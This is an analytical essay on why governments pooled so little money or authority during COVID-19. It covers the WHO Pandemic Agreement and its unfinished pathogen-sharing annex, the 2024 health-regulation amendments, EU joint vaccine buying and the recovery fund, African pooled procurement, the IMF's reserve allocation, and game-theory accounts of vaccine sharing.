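Poorer countries fear that they will hand over a pathogen and then wait for the vaccine. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines gave poorer countries a larger example of the same problem. The opinion article *Pandemic Talks*, in Health Policy Watch, argues that Europe is knowingly blocking fairer access. In September 2026 Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, rejected the EU's complaint that contracts were too "transactional", saying there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

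Richer countries fear delay and concealment, so many of them, along with other countries, want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the EU worries that a country might otherwise not report a pathogen that posed no immediate risk. Some governments object that they may find new viruses in remote animal populations, where nobody is in danger, and want to assess the risk first. KAS, a German political foundation, says Germany and the EU also want the system to protect open science and encourage investment. Wealthier governments argue that compulsory benefits would discourage companies from developing new products.

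There is some evidence against this last fear. The Indonesian dispute led to a WHO framework for pandemic influenza in 2011. Companies that receive flu samples from WHO's laboratories must agree to provide benefits, and WHO has since signed contracts in which most of the large flu vaccine makers promise it part of their production in a pandemic. These companies have not abandoned flu vaccines. But they already had a profitable seasonal market, whereas a company working on an obscure virus may never sell anything, so the same terms could deter it more.

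COVID-19 deserves only part of the credit for the annex, because states had already accepted contracts in return for pathogens under the flu framework nine years before the pandemic, though only for influenza. The annex would extend that arrangement to other diseases, and perhaps to genetic sequences as well as samples.

### Why the talks have taken so long

The two halves of the annex depend on each other. Poorer countries will not accept a duty to share pathogens until they know what they will receive, and richer ones will not guarantee products until they know how quickly and freely they will get the data. A single package could satisfy both. But governments have tried to decide by consensus, so any large bloc can hold out for better terms, and it loses little by missing a deadline. Tedros, the WHO Director-General, told delegates in November that their real deadline was the next pandemic,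 according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*. Nobody knows when that will come, so it gives them no particular date to finish by.

Urgency also faded early. In the first year after the December 2021 decision, the negotiators mostly settled procedure and discussed outlines. They had their first full draft only three months before WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023. The United States left the talks in January 2025. The remaining countries no longer had to deal with a difficult negotiator, but they also lost the country where many of the companies whose products they hoped to share were based.

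Five years is not unusually long for a treaty. The flu framework covered far less and took four years from Indonesia's refusal to the framework's adoption. But if catastrophe speeds agreement, these talks should have moved faster than usual, and they did not do so on the question that mattered most to poorer countries.

### The 2024 changes to the health regulations

States moved faster when they amended existing rules than when they negotiated a new treaty. They adopted changes to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, on the last day of the Assembly at which the treaty negotiators missed their deadline. Under the regulations, the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them or reserved its position, whereas the Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it. The amendments moved faster partly because of this difference in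 procedure and partly because they required less of states.

The best-known change is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one when an international health emergency caused by an infectious disease meets four conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely within and between several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It exceeds the capacity of health systems there, or is at high risk of doing so.
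3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires a rapid, fair and better coordinated international response across whole governments and societies.

The first three criteria require only a high risk, so the Director-General could plausibly have declared a pandemic emergency at the end of January 2020, when fewer than 100 cases were known outside China. The declaration would have been a stronger warning, but it would not have obliged any government to do more.

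The new level would matter more if the annex came into force, because declaring it would trigger the manufacturers' duty to supply WHO. One international official could then redirect part of the world's vaccine production, which no WHO official had the power to do in 2020.

The amendments also require each state to name a national authority for the regulations. They create a committee of states to help with implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding, but the committee cannot punish anyone and contributions to the mechanism are voluntary. The amendments therefore gave states somewhat more duties but left them on the fourth level of the scale, where the regulations had already put them.

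The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, while it was leaving WHO. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected to vague wording and warned that the amendments could encourage censorship. Under the amended text, governments should be able to address misinformation when they communicate risks, but WHO gets no power over what anyone publishes. Italy also rejected the amendments in July 2025. Canada accepted them, and they took effect there on 19 May 2026, eight months later than in most countries, as Rebel News reports.

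### The campaign against the treaty

Opponents have claimed since 2022 that the treaty and the amendments would transfer power from elected governments to WHO. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries should not cede authority to WHO. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to reject both texts. Campaigners in several countries warned that WHO would be able to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

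The adopted Agreement contradicts that warning. The examples in Article 22 match the campaign's claims so closely that negotiators probably chose them to answer those claims. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet that opposes the treaty, quotes Article 22. Its main complaint is that Canada's members of parliament would not vote on ratification. That is accurate, but it is true of treaties in general. The Canadian government normally puts a signed treaty before parliament for 21 sitting days, and the cabinet then decides whether to ratify it.

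The campaign had a better basis in 2022 than it does now. One amendment to the health regulations that governments proposed that year would have removed the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations. Another would have had states "undertake to follow" the recommendations during an emergency. WHO would still have had no means of enforcing them, but the legal position would have changed. Other governments removed both amendments before the vote in 2024, so critics who cite them as part of the current regulations are relying on abandoned drafts.

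A different objection comes from Ramesh Thakur, a former UN official, and David Bell, a former WHO doctor, who lead the International Health Reform Project. According to A Sense of Place Magazine's *Pandemic Preparedness*, they argue that WHO's plans exaggerate the risk of pandemics and would take money from diseases that kill more people in poor countries, such as malaria and tuberculosis. Estimates put the cost of preparedness at around $31 billion a year. This is an argument about priorities, and Article 22 doesn't address it. But the Agreement doesn't commit any government to spend a particular amount.

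It is hard to say how much the campaign weakened the text. It helped make sovereignty a public issue in the United States, Slovakia and Italy, none of which supported the Agreement in the 2025 vote. But it does not explain the delay since then. In the talks on the annex, the governments that insist most on sovereignty are often poorer ones that want more international obligations for companies. They claim control over the pathogens found on their territory because it is their main leverage. The Assembly accepted the principle in its resolution, which reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their biological resources.

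### A weak treaty or a considerable achievement?

WSWS, a socialist site, calls the Agreement "toothless", which is close to true of its duties to share and to refrain from export bans. Governments could repeat almost everything they did in 2020 and 2021, including banning exports and ordering several doses per person, without clearly breaking the adopted text. They knew what harm those policies had done when they wrote it. Their choice of this text is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than their behaviour during the emergency, because by 2025 they were no longer choosing under pressure.

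Supporters can answer that any binding text was hard to get, because the world's largest donor was leaving WHO and other governments were cutting aid. Still, no country voted against the Agreement. The head of the drug industry's international federation called it "a starting point" (Dawn, 2025), and developing countries and charities welcomed it although they did not get everything they wanted. The parties will also meet regularly and can add protocols or amend the text, by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

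Whether the Agreement counts as an achievement depends mostly on its annex. If every manufacturer that used the system had to sign a contract, WHO would control a supply of vaccines from the first day of production, which COVAX never did. If contracts were optional, WHO might control very little, and the Agreement would consist largely of promises to consider or attempt measures and regular meetings where governments reported on them.

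Neither outcome would bring the leading rivals under shared control. China supported the Agreement, but the United States is staying outside it. If other states eventually pool a fifth of their companies' vaccines, they would do so without the United States, whose companies developed two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines.

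## Where did states pool money or authority?

States pooled more during the pandemic than the disputes over masks, vaccines and the treaty suggest. In March 2020 some members of the European Union blocked mask exports. By late July EU members were buying vaccines together and had agreed to borrow €750 billion jointly. African governments also bought vaccines as a group. In 2021 the members of the International Monetary Fund, including the United States and China, approved the largest creation of reserve assets in the fund's history.

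### Joint vaccine purchasing in the European Union

The EU's treaties leave most health policy to national governments, and at the start of 2020 the Commission had no power to buy vaccines for them. An existing procedure let member states buy medical supplies jointly, but it was too slow for an emergency. In April, member states amended an emergency regulation so that the Commission could negotiate contracts on their behalf, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

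The Commission did not yet have a plan for using this power, and Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands went ahead with their own buying alliance. On 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with the four countries for up to 400 million doses. The Commission warned that separate purchases would raise the price for everyone and leave some countries without vaccine, as Science|Business' *EU’s COVID-19 vaccines plan aims to avoid ‘harmful competition’ between member states* (2020) reports. Within a week the Commission had taken over the four countries' deal and begun negotiating for all 27 members.

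A steering board with one representative from each member state supervised the talks and approved contracts before they were signed. Commission officials and representatives of seven member states (Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) negotiated the contracts. They could open talks with a company once at least four member states supported it.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020) sets out the terms for buying vaccines jointly. Member states promised not to start their own advance purchases from any manufacturer in the joint procedure. If the Commission planned a contract that obliged members to buy, each had five working days to opt out, and the contract then bound every government that had not done so. A government that opted out could approach the manufacturer only after the EU had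 signed. The members still bought the doses themselves and ran their own vaccination campaigns.

These commitments were binding. Pfizer sued Poland in a Brussels court in 2023 for refusing to take more of the doses it had ordered through the scheme.

Each EU member could buy a share of the vaccine doses in proportion to its population, and others could take any part it declined. Some poorer members turned down Pfizer doses and relied on AstraZeneca's cheaper vaccine, which then arrived late. In April 2021 most members gave up part of an early Pfizer delivery to provide 2.85 million more doses to five countries that had fallen behind. Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia kept their full shares.

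Britain, then in its transition out of the EU, could have joined the EU's joint purchasing of vaccines. Its ambassador to the EU, Tim Barrow, declined in *Letter from Tim Barrow to Ilze Juhansone* (2020) because Britain would have had to stop its own talks with the manufacturers the EU was negotiating with and would have had no say over price, volume or delivery.

Some members also tested the rule. The writer of a letter released by the Dutch Ministry of Health had heard that certain governments might sign separate contracts, and reminded them that their promise was binding under EU law. Germany arranged to get 30 million extra doses from BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner. Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, which the rule did not cover because the EU was not negotiating with their manufacturers. Still, no member left the scheme, and nearly all the vaccine Europeans received came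 through it.

By November 2021 the European Commission had signed contracts with eight companies for up to 4.6 billion vaccine doses, at an expected cost of €71 billion. AstraZeneca supplied 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million, and the EU vaccinated more slowly than Britain or the United States until the summer. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU set up its buying team two months after Britain did. None of the EU's advance contracts explicitly gave it priority if vaccine ran short, whereas four of Britain's five did. Pooling was partly responsible for the late start, since the Commission had to wait for a mandate from member states, but it does not explain the weak contracts, because a buyer for 450 million people had at least as much bargaining power as Britain.

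In one case the European Commission went beyond the authority member states had given it. In March 2021 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, held the preliminary talks for the largest vaccine contract without the joint negotiating team. The contract covered up to 1.8 billion Pfizer doses. The European Court of Auditors asked for records of the talks and received none.

Joint purchasing combined a common fund for advance payments (the third level on the scale) with a binding rule against separate deals (the fourth). It fell short of the sixth level because a government could opt out of any contract that obliged it to buy. The 2020 agreement covered only COVID-19 vaccines. In 2022 the EU adopted permanent rules for central purchasing in health emergencies, but the Commission can use them only when governments activate them.

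### The recovery fund

The EU's recovery fund, Next Generation EU, was a much larger pool. It works as follows:

1. The Commission borrows from investors by selling bonds, which the EU budget guarantees. All 27 members had to ratify an increase in the amount the EU can demand from them.
2. Each government writes a plan of investments and reforms, and the other governments approve it by a weighted majority.
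3. The Commission pays in instalments as the government meets the targets in its plan.
4. Governments repay their own loans. The EU budget repays the money that went out as grants, starting in 2028 and finishing by 2058.

Under its pandemic recovery agreement, the EU borrowed for the first time on such a scale to give members money that they would not individually have to pay back. It already had joint debt, although EU Law Live's *The European deal for post-pandemic economic recovery* describes the agreement as opening the door to it for the first time. Before the pandemic the EU owed about €51 billion, mostly from loans it had passed on to governments in difficulty.

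Grants therefore moved money between countries. Germany pays roughly a quarter of the EU budget. If that share holds, it will pay for about €90 billion of the €360 billion in grants from the fund's main programme and receive about €30 billion. Germany had resisted common debt throughout the euro crisis a decade earlier, but in May 2020 it joined France in proposing a €500 billion fund made up entirely of grants. This is the pandemic's clearest case of a powerful government changing its mind about pooling because of a catastrophe.

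Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which the press called the "frugal" states, opposed the fund outright, especially direct transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Council Brokers Historic Stimulus Pact*. Finland shared many of their demands. The frugal states argued that each country should be responsible for its own debts, and that grants would make taxpayers in careful countries pay for others' failure to save or reform. Supporters replied that no government had caused its country to be hit hardest by the virus. Loans would also have added to Italy's debt, which already exceeded a year's national income.

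EU leaders had to agree unanimously, so any one of these states could have blocked the fund. They reached a compromise on 21 July after almost five days of talks, as Drachenberg (2020) recounts for the European Parliament's research service. The amounts below are in 2018 prices.

| | Commission's plan, May 2020 | Agreement, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | €500 billion | €390 billion |
| Loans | €250 billion | €360 billion |
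| Approval of national plans | By the Commission, with a committee of member states | By governments, any of which can ask EU leaders to discuss another's missed targets and so delay its payment |
| Discounts on budget contributions | Phased out gradually | Kept, and raised for Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden |
| Cutting funds over breaches of the rule of law | Automatic unless a weighted majority of governments objected | Only if a weighted majority approved |

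The "frugal" states accepted common debt in return for smaller grants, more control over how others spent them and lower payments of their own. The last change in the table mainly suited Hungary and Poland, which then blocked the package for several weeks that autumn to limit the rule further.

Governments eventually took little more than half of the loans on offer. The fund's main programme came to €360 billion in grants and €213 billion in loans at current prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). The EU had paid out €450 billion of this by early October 2026 and was due to pay the remaining €123 billion by the end of the year.

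### Has common borrowing become permanent?

The fund was legally a single, temporary programme and is closing on schedule, but whether the borrowing will stay temporary is still politically unsettled. In November 2026 EU leaders negotiated for 16 hours over the 2028–34 budget without agreeing. One dispute was whether to postpone up to €30 billion of repayments by issuing new bonds, according to Fakti's *EU discusses debt deferment amid budget dispute* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. France and Italy supported the idea, while Germany and the Netherlands replied that governments had designed the borrowing as a one-off and had made repayment a legal obligation.

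Higher interest rates have strengthened the opponents' case. The EU's auditors estimate that interest on the grants could cost about €93 billion between 2028 and 2034, as Gândul's *UE se împrumută tot mai scump* (2026) reports. Germany has also changed sides. At the November summit it joined the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Belgium in refusing side talks on a larger budget than they wanted, according to Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026).

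But the EU has continued to borrow. Its economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, says common debt "is already reality", citing the recovery fund, defence loans and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine (Adnkronos' *Debito comune Ue, Dombrovskis*). The Commission has proposed another facility for future crises. Scope Ratings, a credit rating agency, thinks the EU is in practice becoming a permanent funding mechanism (Philenews' *Προϋπολογισμός ΕΕ*).

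Both descriptions are partly right. Governments have continued to borrow together, but the later programmes only lend the money. The recovery fund also gave members grants, which the "frugal" states had opposed most.

### Joint purchasing in Africa

African governments struggled to buy masks and tests in the spring of 2020, when producers were restricting exports. In June the African Union opened an online platform where they could order supplies together, and in November it set up a team to buy vaccines. The team signed a contract with Johnson & Johnson in March 2021 for 220 million doses, with an option on another 180 million. The EU, with about a third as many people, had reserved the same total from the company five months earlier.

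African buyers lacked the money to pay for vaccines in advance, so Afreximbank, a trade bank owned mainly by African governments and investors, guaranteed up to $2 billion of orders, and countries could repay in instalments. Monthly deliveries began in August 2021. The African Union still had little control over production. Johnson & Johnson was shipping vaccine to Europe from a South African factory that bottled it, and stopped only after African officials protested. By spring 2022 supply exceeded demand, and the African buyers declined an option to buy more doses from Moderna.

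This arrangement reached the third level of the scale because governments shared a buyer and a financial guarantee. Unlike EU members, they did not promise to stop buying separately. In 2024 African leaders endorsed a lasting successor, the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism, which is meant to buy medicines and tests as well as vaccines. The mechanism grew out of the pandemic, but the African Union's disease control agency, which leads it, dates from 2017.

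### The Pandemic Fund and the IMF's reserves

Global pools of money were either small or left each government in control of its share. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays poorer countries to improve laboratories, disease monitoring and training. Donor and recipient governments have the same number of votes on its board. Both the United States and China contributed, so it meets the condition that rivals take part.

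WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. Donors pledged about $2 billion to the fund at first and nearly $1 billion more in 2024, much of it an American offer that depended on Congress. Even if paid in full, these pledges would cover less than four months of the estimated gap. By 2025 the fund had awarded roughly $885 million to projects in 75 countries. The fund is a case of the third level, but its board decides very little because governments gave it so little money.

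The IMF contributed far more, creating special drawing rights worth about $650 billion in August 2021. Governments can exchange these reserve assets for dollars, euros or other major currencies, and they pay interest on what they use. The IMF had the power to create them before the pandemic and had made three earlier general allocations, the last in 2009.

An IMF allocation of special drawing rights needs 85 percent of members' votes, and the United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block one. The Trump administration opposed an allocation in 2020, and the Biden administration supported one a year later. The change of president explains the American reversal better than the rise in the death toll over that year.

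The IMF distributes these reserves according to each member's financial stake rather than its need. Low-income countries together received about $21 billion, while the United States received about $113 billion. Richer members later promised to make about $100 billion available to poorer ones, mostly as loans through IMF trusts. Only that part resembles a common fund, because the rest stays in national accounts and each government decides how to use it.

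Both sums were small compared with the roughly $17 trillion that governments had committed to their own economies by late 2021. Welsh notes that governments came to synchronise this spending, which is coordination at the second level, but that national action remained far larger than joint efforts.

### Scientific data

Scientists cooperated more readily than governments did. Laboratories had posted more than 15 million genetic sequences of the virus on the GISAID database by the end of 2023. WHO's Solidarity trial tested possible treatments under a common plan, so that hospitals could combine their results. Its October 2020 results, from more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries, indicated that hydroxychloroquine, remdesivir and two other treatments did little or nothing to prevent deaths in hospital.

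In June 2020, researchers running Britain's RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors elsewhere could act on the result at once. England's health service later estimated that the drug had saved a million lives worldwide by March 2021, although the estimate extrapolates from limited data on how many patients received it.

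This cooperation may have saved more lives than any pooled fund outside Europe, but it is only at the first level of the scale because no shared body could demand data. China withheld early sequences, though its scientists later contributed many. Companies were less willing to share what they could sell. WHO opened a voluntary pool for patents and manufacturing knowledge in May 2020, but none of the large Western vaccine makers joined.

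### What the stronger cases had in common

The two EU schemes had a limited purpose or duration and an institution with legal powers. Their members had close economic ties, and few were rivals. Comparing the schemes with weaker cases shows that these conditions helped but did not guarantee pooling.

| Case | Institution with legal powers | Close economic ties | Few rivals | Limited purpose or duration | Result |
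|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU recovery fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large common debt |
| EU vaccine purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joint contracts |
| Masks within the EU, early March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | National export bans |
| African vaccine purchasing | Weak | Limited | Yes | Yes | Joint contracts |
| IMF allocation | Yes | Mixed | No | Yes | Reserves for each member |
| COVAX | No | Mixed | No | Yes | A pool that rich buyers bypassed |

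The Option Space, a newsletter about how past shocks led to international agreements, puts existing institutions first among the conditions that help such agreements form. In the case of the mask bans, existing institutions helped only after the fact. The Commission used powers it already had to get the bans lifted within weeks, but those powers had not prevented them.

The ability to create new powers quickly also matters more than existing powers. Monika Hohlmeier, a member of the European Parliament, recalled that the Commission had to act at first without formal authority, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors’ report on vaccine procurement discussed in European Parliament*. Article 122 of the EU's main treaty lets governments adopt emergency economic measures by weighted majority, without a new treaty. They used it for vaccine purchasing and the recovery fund. WHO's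 members have no equivalent, so giving WHO comparable powers takes years of negotiation.

Economic dependence gave the "frugal" states a reason to help countries that bought their exports, but it did not always lead states to share. German and Italian factories depended on each other just as much in March 2020, when Germany stopped sending masks. The United States and China traded more than $500 billion of goods a year but did not pool medical supplies.

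Even close allies can fail to pool, as the United States and Britain did when they signed separate vaccine contracts. American and Chinese officials both supported the IMF allocation, so rivalry doesn't rule out every joint decision. Welsh suggests starting some schemes with fewer members and expanding them later. The EU's experience supports starting small, but Britain's refusal to join shows why expansion is hard. A newcomer has to give up its own negotiations and accept rules that others have written.

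The EU recovery fund was easier to accept because its opponents could tell voters that it would happen only once. COVAX was limited to one disease, but it still could not stop rich countries from buying vaccines elsewhere. A narrow purpose reduces what a government gives up in future, but its voters still want scarce doses now.

None of these conditions changed much within the EU between March and July 2020, so they cannot explain why its members first hoarded masks and then pooled vaccines and debt. Members probably changed course partly because sharing masks in March meant taking them from hospitals at home that week, whereas the vaccines did not yet exist in June and the EU will not begin repaying the money borrowed for the grants until 2028.

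## Why did so many deaths lead to so little pooling?

Three reviews of the pandemic agree that governments failed to cooperate, but they give different reasons. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which WHO convened at its members' request, blamed a lack of leadership. In *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic*, it asked presidents and prime ministers to take charge of pandemic policy through a new Global Health Threats Council. A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* put more weight on attitudes. According to CIDRAP's *Lancet Commission on COVID-19 response*, its 28 experts condemned "excessive nationalism" and asked governments to adopt "prosociality", meaning that they should serve society as a whole. In a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Welsh draws on research into international cooperation and looks at incentives instead.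 She thinks some analysts assumed too quickly that states shared interests.

These explanations imply different responses to the next catastrophe. If leaders or attitudes were at fault, states with better ones might pool control after a similar shock. If governments were following their interests, they would probably respond in a similar way again, whoever was in charge.

### Three kinds of public good

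A public good, such as clean air, is hard to keep anyone from using, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Governments tend to supply too little of such goods because each can benefit from what others provide. The severity of this problem depends on how their contributions combine. In an invented example, three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 1.

| What the result depends on | Result | Result if the third country raises its effort to 2 | Pandemic example |
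|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest contributor | min(9, 6, 1) = 1 | 2 | Stopping a new virus before it spreads |
| The best contributor | max(9, 6, 1) = 9 | 9 | Inventing a vaccine |
| The sum of all efforts | 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 | 17 | Reducing the infections in which new variants can arise |

When the result depends on the weakest contributor, a rich country gains nothing by doing more at home but gains a lot by helping the country that is doing least. No country can safely leave the work to others either. A flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section, so a household that neglects its section floods itself and everyone else. Economists have used this to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, and it is probably the best theoretical reason to expect catastrophe to lead to cooperation. *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020) applies similar reasoning to COVID-19.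 If one country relaxes its controls and has an outbreak, all the others suffer, so governments need to cooperate as well as coordinate.

COVID-19 resembled the flood wall for only a few weeks. The Panel calls February 2020 a lost month, when governments could still have contained the virus but mostly waited until cases rose steeply. It also found WHO's alert system too slow. The Lancet commission listed the late notification of the first cases among the failures, while WHO objected that the commission had misjudged the speed and scope of WHO's response. Few people outside China had died at that stage, so the deaths that might have persuaded governments to act together came after the period when joint action would have helped most.

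The flood wall example also assumes that every household can afford to build. Many countries could not afford enough laboratories or contact tracers, so richer ones would have had to pay, and each would have preferred that another did. Economists who have applied the theory to COVID-19 are therefore more hopeful about goods that depend on the best contributor, because one rich government or company can supply them alone. Vaccine development fits this expectation. CEPI, the vaccine research fund, was sponsoring early candidates by 20 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 known cases. By November, an American government agency had invested $14 billion in vaccines, treatments and tests, according to the Panel. Developing a vaccine required states to pool little authority, which helps explain why it went so much better than distribution.

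A finished dose is not a public good, because only one person can receive it and its owner can refuse to sell it. Only its effects on the epidemic, such as slower spread and fewer variants, benefit everyone. In *How Will COVID-19 Impact on the Governance of Global Health* (2020), experts describe some countries as treating the competition for scarce supplies as a "win-lose game", in which they would get more if others got less. That description was largely accurate for doses already in a warehouse.

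### When two rich countries decide whether to share

Suppose countries A and B have vaccinated their older people and each has one batch of vaccine left. A batch prevents 500 deaths in the country that keeps it. If a country instead sends its batch to a pool for poorer countries, the batch slows the virus enough to prevent 300 deaths in A and 300 in B. The table shows the number of deaths prevented in each country, with A's number first.

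| | B pools its batch | B keeps its batch |
|---|---|---|
| **A pools its batch** | 600, 600 | 300, 800 |
| **A keeps its batch** | 800, 300 | 500, 500 |

A prevents more deaths at home by keeping its batch, whatever B does (800 instead of 600 if B pools, 500 instead of 300 if B doesn't). The same is true for B. So both keep their vaccine and prevent 500 deaths each, although pooling would have prevented 600 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a body with authority over both batches would make both countries safer.

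That conclusion depends on how much each rich country benefits from batches sent abroad. If a pooled batch prevented only 200 deaths in each rich country, pooling both would prevent 400 in each, fewer than the 500 prevented by keeping them. No agreement between A and B could then make both better off, and sharing would be a sacrifice. If a pooled batch prevented more than 500 deaths in each, both governments would send theirs without an agreement. A binding agreement therefore helps both only when a pooled batch prevents between 250 and 500 deaths in each country. With ten rich countries instead of two, the lower limit falls to 50, because each would benefit from ten pooled batches, though more governments would then have to keep the agreement.

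The example also suggests why a large death toll might not lead to pooling. If the virus were twice as deadly, every number in the table would double, and both governments would still keep their vaccine. A catastrophe changes the decision only if it raises the benefit of joint action more than it raises the benefit of acting alone.

Welsh argues that commentators have paid too much attention to free riding, in which a country benefits from a public good without contributing. Poorer countries may receive outbreak warnings that richer ones paid for, but a warning is of little use to a government that cannot afford to act on it. She considers distribution the main problem, because countries differ in what they need and in what they can do for themselves. Poorer countries, whose people would gain most from the pooled batches, do not appear in the table because A and B make the decision.

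Modelling by Moore and colleagues gives her view some support. In it, sharing vaccines from the start of 2021 raised deaths in high-income countries by 22 percent, so sharing would have been a sacrifice, at least in lives. Economic estimates suggest that rich countries would have gained. In May 2021 the IMF proposed a $50 billion plan to vaccinate the world. It estimated that ending the pandemic faster could add about $9 trillion to world output by 2025, with roughly 40 percent of the gain going to rich countries. Even if the IMF had overestimated that gain tenfold, rich countries would have received about $360 billion, several times the cost of the plan.

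Donors still did not provide enough money. By late October 2021 they had pledged $18.9 billion to the international programme for vaccines, tests and treatments, about half of its original budget. Welsh puts the remaining gap at $14.3 billion after adjustments, which was less than 0.1 percent of what governments had committed to their own economies. Her argument is more convincing about doses than about money. Free riding, with each donor waiting for the others to pay, explains the gap better than a conflict over scarce goods does, since any of them could easily have afforded the sum.

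### Could rich countries protect themselves?

During the pandemic, officials often repeated that no one was safe until everyone was safe. Welsh calls this a powerful moral imperative but points out that not every government accepted it as a matter of medicine or politics. She contrasts infectious disease with climate change, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so emissions elsewhere can cancel out one country's cuts. A vaccination campaign still helps the country that runs it when there are outbreaks abroad, and a rich country with good information can close its borders, buy vaccines and treat the sick whatever poorer countries do.

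If this is right, the governments best able to act alone should be the least willing to pool. Much of the record fits that prediction. The United States and Britain had their own drug industries and signed separate vaccine contracts, while African governments, which had little bargaining power individually, bought together. In the EU, struggling governments were the first to ask for common debt. Italy and Spain were among nine members that called for it on 25 March 2020, two months before Germany agreed.

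The United States and Britain are also the hardest cases to explain, because they failed to protect their people in 2020 and still did not pool control. The Panel compared 28 countries and found that leadership and competence had mattered more than money. Thailand and Vietnam, for example, contained the virus early when many richer countries did not. One possible answer is that, even after failing, a government only has to expect its next national measure to help more than a joint one, and by mid-2020 rich governments had good reason to expect that of vaccines. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, since any government that acts alone can be said to have expected it to work.

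*Globalisation, rising authoritarianism, declining solidarity, and retreating multilateralism* takes the opposite view of self-protection, arguing that COVID-19 showed withdrawal from joint efforts to be self-defeating and that rich countries cannot contain outbreaks by sealing their borders. The rapid spread of Omicron supports this claim for infections, but the claim is less accurate for deaths. New Zealand's closed borders kept the virus at low levels until most adults had been vaccinated, which prevented many deaths even though the virus eventually got through. Governments seem to still trust border restrictions. The same article criticises the United States and Canada for imposing travel bans on African countries during a later Ebola emergency.

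### Deaths at different times and ages

Shared danger may encourage cooperation less when it reaches countries one after another. Welsh notes that a nuclear attack does its damage at once, whereas a pandemic reaches countries at different times and gives some a chance to adapt. Deaths from COVID-19 peaked in Italy in March 2020, in India in the spring of 2021 and in China in the winter of 2022–23, after the Chinese government abandoned its policy of eliminating the virus. At almost any moment, a government asked to help was either dealing with its own emergency or had recently come out of one and feared another.

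Wilkinson and colleagues similarly attribute reform after the 2007–08 financial crisis partly to harm that struck all major economies alike. In the pandemic, economic losses hit countries closer together in time than deaths did, and the largest pools were financial. But this may also have a cause unrelated to timing, since governments can borrow more money during an emergency but no one can borrow masks that factories have not yet made.

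Staggered harm can make sharing easier, since a place that is past its peak can lend to one that is approaching it. Oregon sent 140 ventilators to New York in April 2020, when New York's hospitals were filling and Oregon's were not. German hospitals treated patients from Italy and France that spring. Exchanges like these require the lender to believe that it will get help in return. American states share a federal government and expect to deal with one another indefinitely. A country that lent ventilators to a distant country in 2020 had no court or common authority to secure their return, so the different timing of outbreaks was an obstacle mainly because countries could not rely on each other's promises.

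The risk of death also rose steeply with age. Before vaccines, by one estimate, an infected person's chance of dying was roughly 1 in 1,700 at age 30, 1 in 100 at age 60 and 1 in 5 at age 90. Young people may therefore have been less inclined to demand drastic action. But older people in rich countries vote in large numbers, so their greater risk may not have reduced the pressure on governments.

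Age had a clearer effect on what countries wanted from cooperation. About half of Africa's people are under 20, and malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Welsh observes that pandemic preparedness is not every government's first health priority, and that some need to spend on basic care. For those governments, a stronger global alarm system would have meant new duties to serve other countries' priorities. This helps to explain why they bargained for money and vaccines rather than a more powerful WHO, and it suggests that both rich and poorer countries resisted pooling.

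### Rivalry between the United States and China

The Lancet commission listed the major powers' failure to collaborate among the reasons so many people died. An opinion article in Time from the end of 2021 is harsher about Beijing and Washington. It argues that Beijing tried above all to avoid blame while Washington under Trump showed little interest in a joint response, and contrasts this with the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 worked together under Presidents Bush and Obama. The article calls the collapse of US-Chinese cooperation on public health avoidable. A stronger version of the explanation would be that relations had deteriorated too far by 2020 for a shared danger to bring the two countries together.

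Removing the rivalry between states would not have been enough to make them pool control, since even allies imposed mask export bans on one another and signed separate vaccine contracts. Rivalry is more likely to have affected inspection, since China refused outside audits of its laboratories. But Welsh points out that, as of 2022, no Western government had publicly offered to accept WHO inspections on demand either. If China's objections had been the only obstacle, at least a few democracies would probably have volunteered, because they could have embarrassed China while giving up little themselves.

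The competition also increased the supply of vaccines to poorer countries. China sold and donated doses, mainly to countries in its Belt and Road investment programme, and promised to make two billion available by the end of 2021. Welsh reports that fear of Chinese and Russian influence pushed the United States into vaccine diplomacy of its own. President Biden pledged another 500 million Pfizer doses that autumn and called his country the world's "arsenal of vaccines". Donated doses did not go mainly to the countries with the most cases or the largest populations.

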